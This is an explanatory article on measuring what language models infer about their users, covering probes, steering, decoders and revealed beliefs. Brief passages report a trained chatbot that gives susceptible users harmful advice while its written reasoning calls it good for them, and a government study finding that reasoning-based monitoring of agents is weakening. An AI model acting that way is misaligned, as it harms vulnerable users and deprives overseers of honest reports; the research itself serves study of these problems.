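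A user's feeling of being known is weak evidence that a model is right about them. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor in Melbourne, describes how ChatGPT gave him a summary of his year and a picture of objects that represented his life. He found it accurate and was bothered to notice that he had accepted it without question. He adds that people readily adopt outside classifications as part of how they see themselves, particularly when these seem authoritative.

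For a better test, researchers could record every recommendation shown to thousands of people as it appears, and ask those people in private about their sexuality at the start and a year later. They could then check whether the recommendations predicted who would change their answer.

### Target and the pregnant teenager

An older and more famous story is about the American retailer Target, where a statistician named Andrew Pole built a system that gave women a pregnancy score. Vice reports that he combined customer data with purchases of 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain vitamins. In the story, a father complained to a shop that Target was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby goods, and later learned that she was pregnant.

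*Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) traces how the Target anecdote spread. Pole spoke about his work at a conference in 2010. Charles Duhigg wrote about it in the New York Times in 2012, in "How Companies Learn Your Secrets". An article in Forbes then retold the anecdote with a much more sensational headline.

The evidence for the anecdote is thin. According to a 2020 critique reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the story came from an employee who took part in the conversation with the father, not from Pole. Nobody showed that Target sent the coupons because of the daughter's score. Shops send baby coupons to many households for other reasons, and the story would not have been told if the daughter had turned out not to be pregnant.

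The scoring system could still have ranked customers usefully if this particular story was a coincidence. But even if every detail is true, the daughter presumably knew she was pregnant and had not told her father, so this would not be a case of a system detecting something a person did not know about herself.

### What a difference in treatment shows

A language model's answer depends on a user's message only through the activations that the network computes from it. The data-processing inequality therefore applies again. If z is the user's state, R the activations and A the answer, then

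I(A, z) ≤ I(R, z).

Any information about the user in the answers must also have been in the activations, so a consistent difference in treatment shows that the model encoded something. But a model can also encode information that has little or no effect on its answers. If half of a chatbot's users are depressed, and it suggests a doctor in 45% of its replies to them and 40% of its replies to the others, then whether a reply contains the suggestion provides about 0.002 bits of information about whether that user is depressed, and the activations could easily contain a hundred times as much.

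The model may also be inferring something other than the state researchers are studying. If two versions of a message differ only in when the user wakes, a difference in the advice shows that the model responds to early waking. To conclude that it responds to depression, researchers would have to vary several signs of depression separately and also test early waking with a cause other than depression.

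If the answers show no difference, the model may have formed no estimate. It may also have formed one that is irrelevant to the question. For example, a guess about a user's income could affect which hotels it suggests but not how it explains a tax form. Its developers may have trained it not to comment on people's mental health, or even to deny an estimate it has made. Or the difference may be too small to detect with the number of replies collected.

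Better questions can reduce this uncertainty. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) presents UMPeek, a method for inferring what a personalised assistant has stored about someone from the choices the assistant makes. When a response fits several explanations, UMPeek uses follow-up questions for which those explanations predict different choices. The method recovered stored information on four benchmarks without access to the assistant's records. Researchers who study revealed beliefs take a similar approach. They use a model's answers to later questions to infer what it treats as true of the user.

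Many models now write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. A remark in those steps that the user sounds depressed is good evidence that the model picked up signs of depression, but a model may also pick up such signs without mentioning them. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, Claude's lower confidence in its own behaviour persisted when the researchers switched reasoning off, so it did not depend on written steps. Mentions of the user have also become rarer in most model families. When Askell was the user, the older models GLM-4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 64% and 30% of their reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, add that suppressing an explicit statement about the user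 may not remove the judgment's influence, and may make that influence harder to find.

Even when a model's written reasoning mentions the user, it may misrepresent why the model acts as it does. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained chatbots write down its reasoning before replying to pairs of users who differed only in their character traits. With susceptible users, it almost always presented its harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. They had trained it only on answers that won approval, not on written reasoning.

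*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), which describes tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that this evidence may be getting weaker. A common way to oversee an AI agent is to have another model review its actions and the written reasoning it uses to plan them. The institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. The tests were about catching AI agents that misbehave and did not cover what models infer about users. But if written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to an agent's plans, it will probably also become a poorer guide to what a model has concluded about a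 user.

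## Probes trained on labelled conversations

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and record its activations. Researchers often train probes on these activations to find out what the model encodes about its users. Asking the model directly may be less reliable. Deas and McKeown, in *Artificial Impressions*, found that language models were inconsistent when asked for their impressions of whoever wrote a prompt, and that linear probes recovered those impressions from activations more consistently.

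### How a probe works

Building a probe starts with conversations for which the researchers already know the fact of interest, such as whether the user is over 65. They run each conversation through the model and save the activation at one layer, usually at the last token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole text. Each conversation then supplies a list of numbers h and a label y, which is 1 for users with the property and 0 for the others. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, turns h into a probability:

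p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, w·h is the score of h along the direction w, and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the training conversations. The first term grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability, and the second discourages large weights. The language model itself doesn't change.

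A probe could use the imaginary low-mood direction from earlier, w = (0.6, 0.8), with b = −1. The conversation with the activation (2, 1) scored 2.0, so w·h + b is 1 and the probe gives a 73% probability of low mood. It gives 23% for the conversation that scored −0.2.

The researchers then test the probe on conversations they kept out of its training. They need this step because an activation often has more entries than there are conversations. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, each token's activation at each layer has 3,072 entries. With only 400 conversations, a linear probe could almost always fit every label, even if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. A probe trained on such random labels would do no better than chance on new conversations.

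### Age, gender, education and status

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard University looked for a user model in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot, by training linear probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, played the users in their conversations. Garg (2026) re-examined the results in *How High Is 0.6?*, using between 2,900 and 4,500 of the published conversations per attribute.

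Chen's team built two kinds of probe. Reading probes used the activation after an added prompt that asked the model about the user, and they were right 94% to 98% of the time. Control probes used the activation at the end of the user's own message, and they were right 91% to 96% of the time. The control probes are closer to an ordinary chat, which has no added question about, for example, the user's education. Such a question may make the model work out something it would not otherwise have computed. A reader of *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a LessWrong post about age probes on Llama-3.2-3B, raised a related worry that the added prompt and the topic might affect the probe's results.

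The team also used the control probes to change the model's estimate. Adding a probe's direction to the activations while the model was writing, which is called steering, changed its answers. For example, if the model estimated that a user was poor, its travel suggestions might leave out the more expensive flights.

The team then built a dashboard that showed the four estimates beside the chat and let users change them. Users liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. They knew their own age and gender, so they could tell at once when those estimates were wrong. But someone who hadn't recognised her own depression couldn't check an estimate of it in the same way.

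Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, extended the work to several open-weight chatbots and again found directions for all four attributes. They used causal mediation analysis to measure how much a change in the user's attributes moved the internal estimate, and how much a change in the estimate then moved the answer. Separating these steps matters because a pensioner's message may get a different answer simply for mentioning a pension, regardless of the model's estimate of the user. Chen and colleagues concluded that the internal estimate played a causal role in every model they tested.

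### What word counts can do

Garg asked how much of the 2024 probes' accuracy required a language model. He trained a classifier on the same conversations using only single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and fragments of two to four characters. Its accuracy is a baseline for what simple features of the input already provide.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Word and character counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
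|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

All four reading probes were within the floor's margin of error, and all four control probes scored below the floor. Counts from the users' turns alone reached 91% to 98%, so the clues were in what the imaginary users wrote, not in how the chatbot replied. Unsurprisingly so, since the language models had written these users to reveal the attribute.

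Some of the clues the word counter used were specific to how GPT-3.5 portrays a woman or an old man. When Garg trained it on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

To put a probe's score in proportion, Garg also defines a ceiling, the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the full input. Since activations can't contain more about the user than the conversation does, no probe can beat it except by luck. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

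(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. If predictions from word counts are right 70% of the time, the probe recovers (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70), or half of the gap. If those predictions are right 79% of the time, the same probe recovers only 0.01 / 0.11, or 9%.

Nobody knows the ceiling for the Chen data, so Garg set it to 100%. The gender probe recovers roughly a quarter of the gap between the 92% floor and that ceiling. But the floor could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 94%, which would put the share anywhere from 45% to zero. The gap is so small that the calculation is almost uninformative, so Garg relies on the direct comparison instead.

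Llama-2-Chat could still have a user model despite these results, because an AI with an excellent user model and a program that counts words would both score highly on conversations this easy. The steering results also stand, because word counts don't affect whether a direction influences the answers. But that direction might represent the user's gender or just a feminine way of writing.

Other probes pass Garg's test. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using only statements comparing two numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes were right 97% of the time, while predictions based on word counts were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A convincing test of a user model would similarly train a probe on one set of conversations and test it on another set that reveals the same thing about the user in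 different words.

Low scores are hard to interpret too, because the input may contain little information about what is being probed. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, which required them to infer how much the studies' true effects differed. When he made the studies noisier, the score of a probe for a quantity that depended on this variation fell from 0.64 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. But the highest score the data allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered was about the same as before (78%, then 82%). The same could happen with depression. Someone who hasn't recognised that she is depressed probably says less that would reveal it, so a probe could score poorly even if the model had encoded all the evidence in her messages.

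### When the probe does the work

A probe may also compute an estimate that the model itself never computes. If a model encodes several signs of depression but never combines them, a probe trained on depressed and healthy users will learn to weight the signs and add them up, so the estimate of depression exists only in the probe. A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, can also learn that early waking is weaker evidence of depression when the user has a baby.

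John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 4 and "run" always a 9, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network's training would not lead it to represent random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random one its selectivity. For example, a complex probe might score 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one, while a simple probe scores 95% and 70%. The simple probe is slightly less accurate, but its higher selectivity makes it much better evidence about the network.

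A control task for user models could assign a random label to each possible opening word of a conversation. But this wouldn't have exposed the problem with the Chen data, because a linear probe could fail to learn the random labels, as it should, and still get its whole gender score from the wording. A control task also doesn't rule out that the probe is adding up clues the model represents separately, since even a very simple probe can do that.

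### From open statements to hints

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, came closer to the test needed to answer Garg's objection. They trained probes on 2,500 artificial messages in which users explicitly stated their gender, race and class. Each message also mentioned someone who differed from the user, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probes would have to learn to distinguish the user's attributes from the other person's. They then applied the probes to messages that only hinted at the user's attributes.

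The probes worked when users gave only hints. In the French model Magistral, the gender probe had an AUC of 0.989 on users who gave just a first name. When users mentioned only their job, the gender readings in Alibaba's Qwen3 correlated at 0.87 with the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. The class readings were less consistent, with correlations with hourly wages ranging from 0.40 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A word counter trained on statements like "I'm a woman" would have learned nothing about "nanny" or "Connor", so the link between those words and gender must have come from the language model.

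It is less clear that the link is an estimate of the user. "Nanny" may move activations in the female direction because the word often appears alongside references to women in the training text, regardless of who is using it. The fourth model, OLMo, has public training data, and its gender readings for occupations closely followed the share of women among the people doing those jobs in that data (a correlation of 0.80). For a male nanny, the reading would be wrong. A direction for depression might respond to early waking in the same way, and it would then be right about as often as the stereotype is.

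Whatever the directions represent, they affected the models' answers. As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered a model along the race direction, its forced guess about whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria gradually switched from one to the other. They also tested GPT-5, whose activations they couldn't see. It refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its saved notes mentioned that the user played a sport associated with men, it answered and recommended the stereotypically male job of the two options in 83% of cases. All of their prompts were artificial, and probes trained on open statements can fail on natural conversations.

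A 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B measured which hints matter by changing one feature of a message at a time, such as an emoji, a slang word or the complexity of the grammar. It produced 520 pairs of messages from 48 neutral ones about travel, cooking, money and similar topics. It used copies of the original probes for the four Chen attributes and added one for mood.

Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the estimate of education, while British or American spelling made almost no difference. The pattern of effects was very similar in three other models (correlations of 0.88 to 0.92). In one test, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence, and adding an emoji made the reply focus more on anxiety. When the researcher kept the emoji but steered the gender estimate back to male, that emphasis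 disappeared. This was a single example, but in a follow-up on three small models, steering towards higher socioeconomic status raised the salaries the models recommended by 141%.

The experiment also showed why a probe's probabilities shouldn't be taken at face value. The gender probe gave a neutral question a 94% probability of coming from a man, and adding "As a mum of three" only lowered this to 50%. In the probe's formula, these probabilities correspond to values of 2.75 and 0 for w·h + b. Adding "As a dad of three" instead raised the value by 2.75, to 5.5, or 99.6%. The two phrases therefore had equal and opposite effects, and the "mum" version reached only 50% because the neutral question started so high. Similarly, if a mood probe gives a user a 30% probability of depression, that figure means little without knowing what the probe gives other users.

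The mood probe responded overwhelmingly to explicit emotional language, which people who haven't noticed their own low mood are likely to leave out. It also only partly distinguished the user's feelings from the tone of the conversation, so a cheerful woman asking how to help her depressed sister might get much the same reading as the sister would.

### Distress, depression and emotion

Other researchers have trained probes on emotional and psychiatric labels. These labels came from several sources, and each source limits what a probe can show.

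Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes for seven basic emotions on about 400,000 short texts based on Reddit. They combined automatic classification, rewriting and artificial generation to get equal numbers of texts for each emotion. Nobody asked the writers how they felt, so a text labelled "sad" is one that sounds sad.

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) used labels from existing collections of social media posts about self-harm. Probes trained with the same method on the same four small models had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.82 on one collection and 0.92 to 0.97 on another. The second collection had clearer labels and less figurative language. On the first, the probes missed posts that used metaphors and wrongly flagged mental health campaigns and descriptions of other people's crises. The probes seem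 to have learned to recognise crisis vocabulary better than the writer's own state.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, started from clinical questionnaires instead. They recorded the activations of Google's Gemma-3-27B as it processed descriptions of symptoms, and found a single direction that separated depressive from other text with an AUC of 0.789. The clinical wording ties the direction to an accepted definition of depression. But these descriptions name the symptoms, and the woman who asks about her evening routine doesn't describe herself in clinical terms.

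In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) used a language model to label the user's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above at successive points in two sets of conversations, one of them real chats with ChatGPT. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B learned to reproduce these labels fairly well, with an F1 score of about 0.76 out of 1 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). The researchers then gave Llama real Reddit posts a piece at a time. As the probes' estimate of distress rose from none to the highest level, the share of replies that taught the user something fell from 36% to 8%. A second model showed a similar decline.

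The probes agreed with human ratings of the same posts only 57% of the time. In posts that people had rated as showing no distress, the probes gave that rating to only 18% of turns. The comparison is a little unfair, because people rated whole posts and the probes rated each turn. Star and colleagues reply that their probes only need to recover what Llama treats as distress. But they trained the probes to match another rater's labels, so the probes could succeed by using anything in the activations that predicts those labels, whether or not Llama treats it as distress.

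Labels from a language model also depend on which model produces them. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models rate 189 interviews, with many variations in wording and scoring. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in symptom scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5%. Pairs of raters that each performed reasonably well, with AUCs of at least 0.70, gave conflicting screening results for 40% of participants on average. A probe trained on one such rater's labels could learn that rater's biases along with the signs of depression.

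Lin compared the ratings with each participant's answers to the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression. Questionnaire scores are better labels than the impressions of a reader or a model, but a classifier can predict them using clues in the interviewer's words. Given only the interviewer's side of the conversation, the models in Lin's study still had a typical AUC of 0.59. As in the study of children's interviews, the questions contained clues. According to *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), earlier work showed that many systems tested on a widely used set of depression interviews were accurate because of the interviewer's scripted prompts. A floor for a depression probe should therefore include everything the other speaker said.

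The same paper describes a study that estimated depression scores from medical notes on 48,594 patients. It points out that clinicians wrote those notes, and that they exist only because the patients had appointments. The lack of patients' own writing is a drawback because training a probe for chatbot users requires text the person wrote, together with a record of that person's state.

### Labels for unrecognised states

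As with the chess concepts, a probe can find only what somebody has thought to label. Researchers already have the concept of unrecognised depression, but hardly any labels for it. If they ask people whether they are depressed, everyone who is depressed without knowing it goes into the healthy group, and the probe is trained to treat their messages as signs of health. Readers who label posts by how distressed they sound will make a similar mistake with anyone who hides distress well or writes only about sleep and work. A symptom questionnaire is more promising, because researchers could use it to look for participants who, like some of the heart patients, score above the threshold but say they are not depressed.

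Lin's 189 interviews would include few people who were depressed without knowing it. About 30% of participants, or 57 people, reached the threshold for depression. If two in five of those did not think they were depressed, there would be only 23 examples, too few to train a probe with thousands of weights reliably. Researchers could instead train the probe on people who know they are depressed and save the 23 for testing. But if the probe then distinguished those 23 from the 132 participants below the threshold with an AUC of 0.70, the margin of error would run from about 0.57 to 0.83. Predictions based on words and topics in the Facebook study had already reached 0.69, so a test this small could not show that the probe had found anything beyond the wording.

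## Reading and changing what a model believes about its user

Labels for users' mental states are scarce, but researchers can predict what the model assumes about a user instead. For example, they can predict whether the model assumes she is depressed, rather than whether she is. The model's answers reveal its assumptions, so researchers can get labels from those answers without interviewing her.

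This target also fits a chatbot's behaviour better, because a chatbot adapts its advice to its estimate of the user, whether or not the estimate is right. If it mistakes a male nanny for a woman, a probe that outputs "woman" has read the model correctly, but researchers who score the probe against the man's real gender will count an error. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) scored their probes in a similar way, against the attributes assigned to their imaginary users.

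### Judging a belief by later answers

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, call the new target a revealed belief because they infer it from the model's answers to later questions instead of asking the model directly. In their example, a user asks where to renew a driving licence, and the model recommends a renewal centre in Tokyo. The question didn't mention nationality, but the answer shows that the model believes the user is Japanese, or at least lives in Japan.

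A single answer could be a fluke, so the researchers add several follow-up questions z₁ to z_k, one at a time, to the same conversation x. A second language model reads each answer and estimates the probability that it assumes a particular value a, such as "Japanese". The revealed belief is the average of these probabilities:

p(a) = (1/k) Σ p(a | answer to x followed by z_i).

If three answers give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7.

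The follow-up questions can distort the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. The model also tends to assume that users are American. For their artificial data, the researchers therefore measured what the model assumed without any information about the user, and kept only examples in which adding the information raised the probability of the right value. For real conversations, they found two requests that worked for gender in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, one for a made-up Wikipedia biography box and one for a made-up obituary. They found none that worked for the 70-billion-parameter version or for any other attribute.

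Depression would probably be even harder to test for. As a follow-up, a researcher might ask the model how to spend a free Sunday, but if the model tells everyone to rest and call a friend, that advice doesn't show whether it believes a particular user is depressed.

It is also debatable whether "belief" is the right word. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checking whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They concluded that this is a useful way to describe highly capable models, and that more capable models are generally more predictable. This supports treating several answers as signs of one estimate, at least in stronger models.

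### Two tests of a readout

A readout is any method that predicts the revealed belief from activations. Choi and colleagues propose two tests for readouts. The consistency test measures how often the readout matches the model's later behaviour. The control test is a form of steering in which researchers edit the activations until the readout changes, for example from "female" to "male", and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way.

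A readout can pass the consistency test and fail the control test. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's activations predicted how settled the agent was on its next action, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. But when the researchers pushed the activations towards a particular action, the agent switched to it in 3.6% of cases, the same as after a random push of equal size. They knew of no steering direction that worked on this model, so they couldn't check whether their technique was at fault. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together make a stronger test than either alone.

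Passing the control test shows that an estimate affects behaviour, but not that a conversation would ever produce that estimate. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explains the difference with an equation for the odds that a model gives to some concept c, as opposed to its absence c′, after reading a text x:

log odds(c | x) = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

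New text changes the second term, which measures the evidence, while steering shifts the total by the same amount whatever the text contains. In the earlier example, 12 uses of "I" gave a 22% probability that the writer was in a certain state. Steering that multiplied the odds by ten would raise this to 73% without any new evidence about the writer.

### A decoder that answers questions about activations

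Choi and colleagues wanted a readout that would work even for attributes with no labels in its training data. They began with 80 attributes, such as marital status and exercise frequency. For each value of an attribute, they had language models write system prompts (hidden instructions at the start of a chat) that revealed the value, and user questions whose best answer depended on it. For example, one system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. They kept the prompt-question pairs for which the model's answer revealed the intended value, which left 78,964 examples for the smaller Llama and 109,514 for the larger one.

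They then trained a decoder, a second copy of the same Llama with a small number of adjustable parameters, to give the answers that the first model's behaviour had revealed. They inserted the first model's activations into the decoder in place of a row of question marks, followed by a question in ordinary English, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is.

The decoder received activations only from the user's message, so it could not read the system prompt directly. This is only a partial precaution, because attention can copy the fact about exercise from the system prompt into the activations for the question about calories.

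The researchers trained the main decoders on 74 attributes and held out six: gender, age group, religion, region, employment and marital status. On most tests, these decoders did about as well as, or better than, asking the model an open question directly, even for attributes they had not been trained on. Linear probes trained on the same artificial data transferred less well to conversations in a different format.

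The hardest test used real conversations from PRISM, whose participants had also filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder for the smaller Llama matched users' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which was better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders. If both figures come from the same conversations, then in at least 12% of them the decoder matched the model's belief but was wrong about the user. Those readings would be counted as errors if the decoder were checked only against the survey answers.

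The 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the model's beliefs were. If Llama believed 70% of the users were men, a program that always answered "male" would match Llama's belief 70% of the time.

For the larger Llama, the decoder's accuracy on users' actual gender was 0.47, compared with 0.26 for asking the model an open question and 0.06 for a multiple-choice question. Random guessing among three genders would score about 0.33, so the low scores from asking are probably due more to the model avoiding naming a gender than to it lacking the information. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, although two models are weak evidence for a trend. The decoder's score is also unimpressive, because if nearly all the participants were men or women, always naming the more common gender would be right about half the time. The researchers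 found no unbiased follow-up for this model, so they could not measure how well the decoder matched the model's revealed beliefs in real conversations.

### Why reading from one layer did not give control

For the control test, the researchers adjusted the first model's activations in 20 small steps, each of which made the decoder more likely to give a chosen answer, such as "Lebanon" for a user whom the model had placed in Switzerland, and then let the model continue from there. They compared a decoder that received activations from every layer with one that received only those from layer 15, near the middle. Both were about equally good at reading the model's beliefs, but only adjustments made with the all-layer decoder reliably changed the model's behaviour. With the single-layer version, the decoder's answer switched to the new value, but the model's responses mostly still reflected the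 old one.

Choi and colleagues report this result without explaining it, but the design of a transformer suggests one reason. As a model writes its answer, attention draws on the user's message at every layer. An edit at layer 15 leaves the layers below it unchanged, so if a user has mentioned eating kimchi every morning, those layers can still pass that along after the edit has replaced "South Korea" with "France".

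Another likely reason is that the procedure searches for any change that alters the decoder's answer, and the model may not use the numbers that the procedure changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found such a mismatch in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and used a probe to read from its activations whether statements were true. They then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

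They then deleted features that appeared on both lists, which flipped the model's answer between true and false for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6% of answers, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Yet deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared ones. An edit designed to change a readout can therefore succeed without changing the model's answer.

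Two other results from Choi's team suggest that the number of layers is not the whole explanation. A decoder that read from inside the attention modules of every layer also failed to control the model. Decoders trained on more general questions read one of the test collections almost perfectly, but controlled the model less well than those trained on user attributes.

The researchers also edited the model without using a decoder. They traced which neurons (individual units inside the MLPs) most influenced the model's answers about a user's country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening the France neurons made the model more likely to treat a user as French, and both decoders' answers shifted the same way. So the single-layer decoder could detect a real change in the model's estimate, even though it was not much use for producing one.

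### Whose inference is it?

Like a probe, a decoder may compute an estimate that the first model never computed. The decoder is a language model, so if it can reconstruct "I wake at four and can't concentrate" from the first model's activations, it can infer that the user is depressed.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with the type of decoder that Choi's team built on. Given Llama's activations, the decoder was right 64% of the time on average on questions about facts such as a country's currency. An ordinary copy of Llama that received only the text also scored 64%.

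They then trained the first model on invented facts about invented people. The decoder had not been trained on these facts, so it could get them only from the first model's activations, and it scored zero on all six kinds of fact. When the researchers instead trained only the decoder on the facts, it still often gave the right answers, including the correct favourite food 45% of the time.

This weakens the consistency test in particular. Choi's decoder starts as a copy of the model it reads, so its own prediction about a user will often match the model's. A fair baseline would give the same decoder the text of the message without the activations. The neuron edits are some evidence that the decoder does more than predict from the text, because they changed both the decoder's answer and the model's behaviour while the user's message stayed the same.

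In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) limited the decoder's input to 16 concepts per token, which a separate component picks from a learned list of 32,768 before anyone asks a question. With enough training, this version matched the unrestricted decoder on gender and age, which the researchers had left out of its question-answering training.

The short list lets people check what an answer was based on. In one example, a system prompt hinted that the user was male, and the user asked about warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The concepts that helped the decoder included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the message. The decoder had apparently identified the user as male from features that respond to men's names. A reading of "depressed" could similarly depend on a feature for insomnia or self-help books.

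### Removing the effect of a hint

The control test can also start from ordinary hints instead of a trained decoder. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that were identical except that one included small cues about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They ran the pairs through five open-weight models and subtracted the activations for the neutral version from those for the version with cues. In the strongest case, the size of this difference correlated at 0.87 with how much the recommendations changed. The correlation was weak for cues that had no effect on the recommendations, such as those suggesting the user was White.

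They then averaged the differences to get a direction for each attribute and removed it while the model wrote its answer. In one set of conversations with Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction lowered the share of films stereotypically associated with the user's race by 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. The edit often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made stereotyping worse. But it sometimes affected other attributes too. In those same conversations, removing the race direction also lowered the share of age-related films by 10 points. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-related films by 17 points and left the share of race-related ones almost unchanged.

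Yan and colleagues do not conclude that the models infer who the user is. A model may recommend a film about Black history because the conversation mentioned Kwanzaa, without estimating the user's race.

The conversations with two kinds of cue are relevant to mental states because these usually show up as several signs at once. The two signals largely combined inside the models, but the films changed 28% to 38% less than the two separate effects added together. If signs of depression work in the same way, a model's advice could reflect less evidence than has built up in its activations.

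### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues designed a readout for both reading and editing from the start. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two identical copies of a language model and doesn't change either. The teacher reads a conversation. The student sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as which emotional state is most likely, and not the conversation itself. A small trainable component compresses one of the teacher's activations into a list of 128 numbers, the user vector, and adds it to the student's activations:

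v = A h_teacher, then h_student becomes h_student + B v.

Training adjusts only A and B. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, 32 times as many as the user vector.

The goal is for the student to answer as the model would if it had read the conversation. The researchers therefore put each question to the model along with the full conversation, using several wordings and orders of the options, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities b̂ are from these target probabilities b:

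D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b log₂(b / b̂), summed over the possible answers.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 70% to "sad" and 30% to "neutral" after processing the conversation, while the student assigns 50% to each. The loss is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits, and it falls to zero when the student assigns the same probabilities as the model. The student doesn't receive the conversation, so all its information about the user comes from the 128 numbers.

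The team used about 58,000 conversations. Nearly half came from real chats, and the rest were prompts written to get around chatbots' safety rules. The 13 attributes included perceived emotional state, which could be neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited. Linear probes could predict the model's stated beliefs from the short user vector almost as well as from the full activation.

To edit a belief, the researchers subtracted the average vector of users the model took to be, say, male from that of users it took to be female, and added the result during a run. They compared this with ordinary steering, which does the same with full activations, and with a random direction. These are the shares of answers that switched:

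| Model | User vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The advantage was largest in Llama. It is partly expected, because training had adjusted B specifically to influence answers to these questions. The percentages also measure what the model states in a multiple-choice test. For open-ended behaviour, Holmov and colleagues give examples, such as a story whose main character changes gender and travel advice that shifts to cheaper options.

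Editing one attribute also affected others. In Llama, answers about the 12 untargeted attributes switched 37% of the time on average, more often than ordinary steering changed its intended target. If an edit from "neutral" to "sad" led a model to recommend seeing a doctor, the advice might have changed because the edit also made the user seem poorer or more trusting of AI. Researchers would need to measure those attributes before concluding that sadness changed the advice.

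Holmov and colleagues also found that what a model takes a user's intentions to be affects whether it refuses a request.

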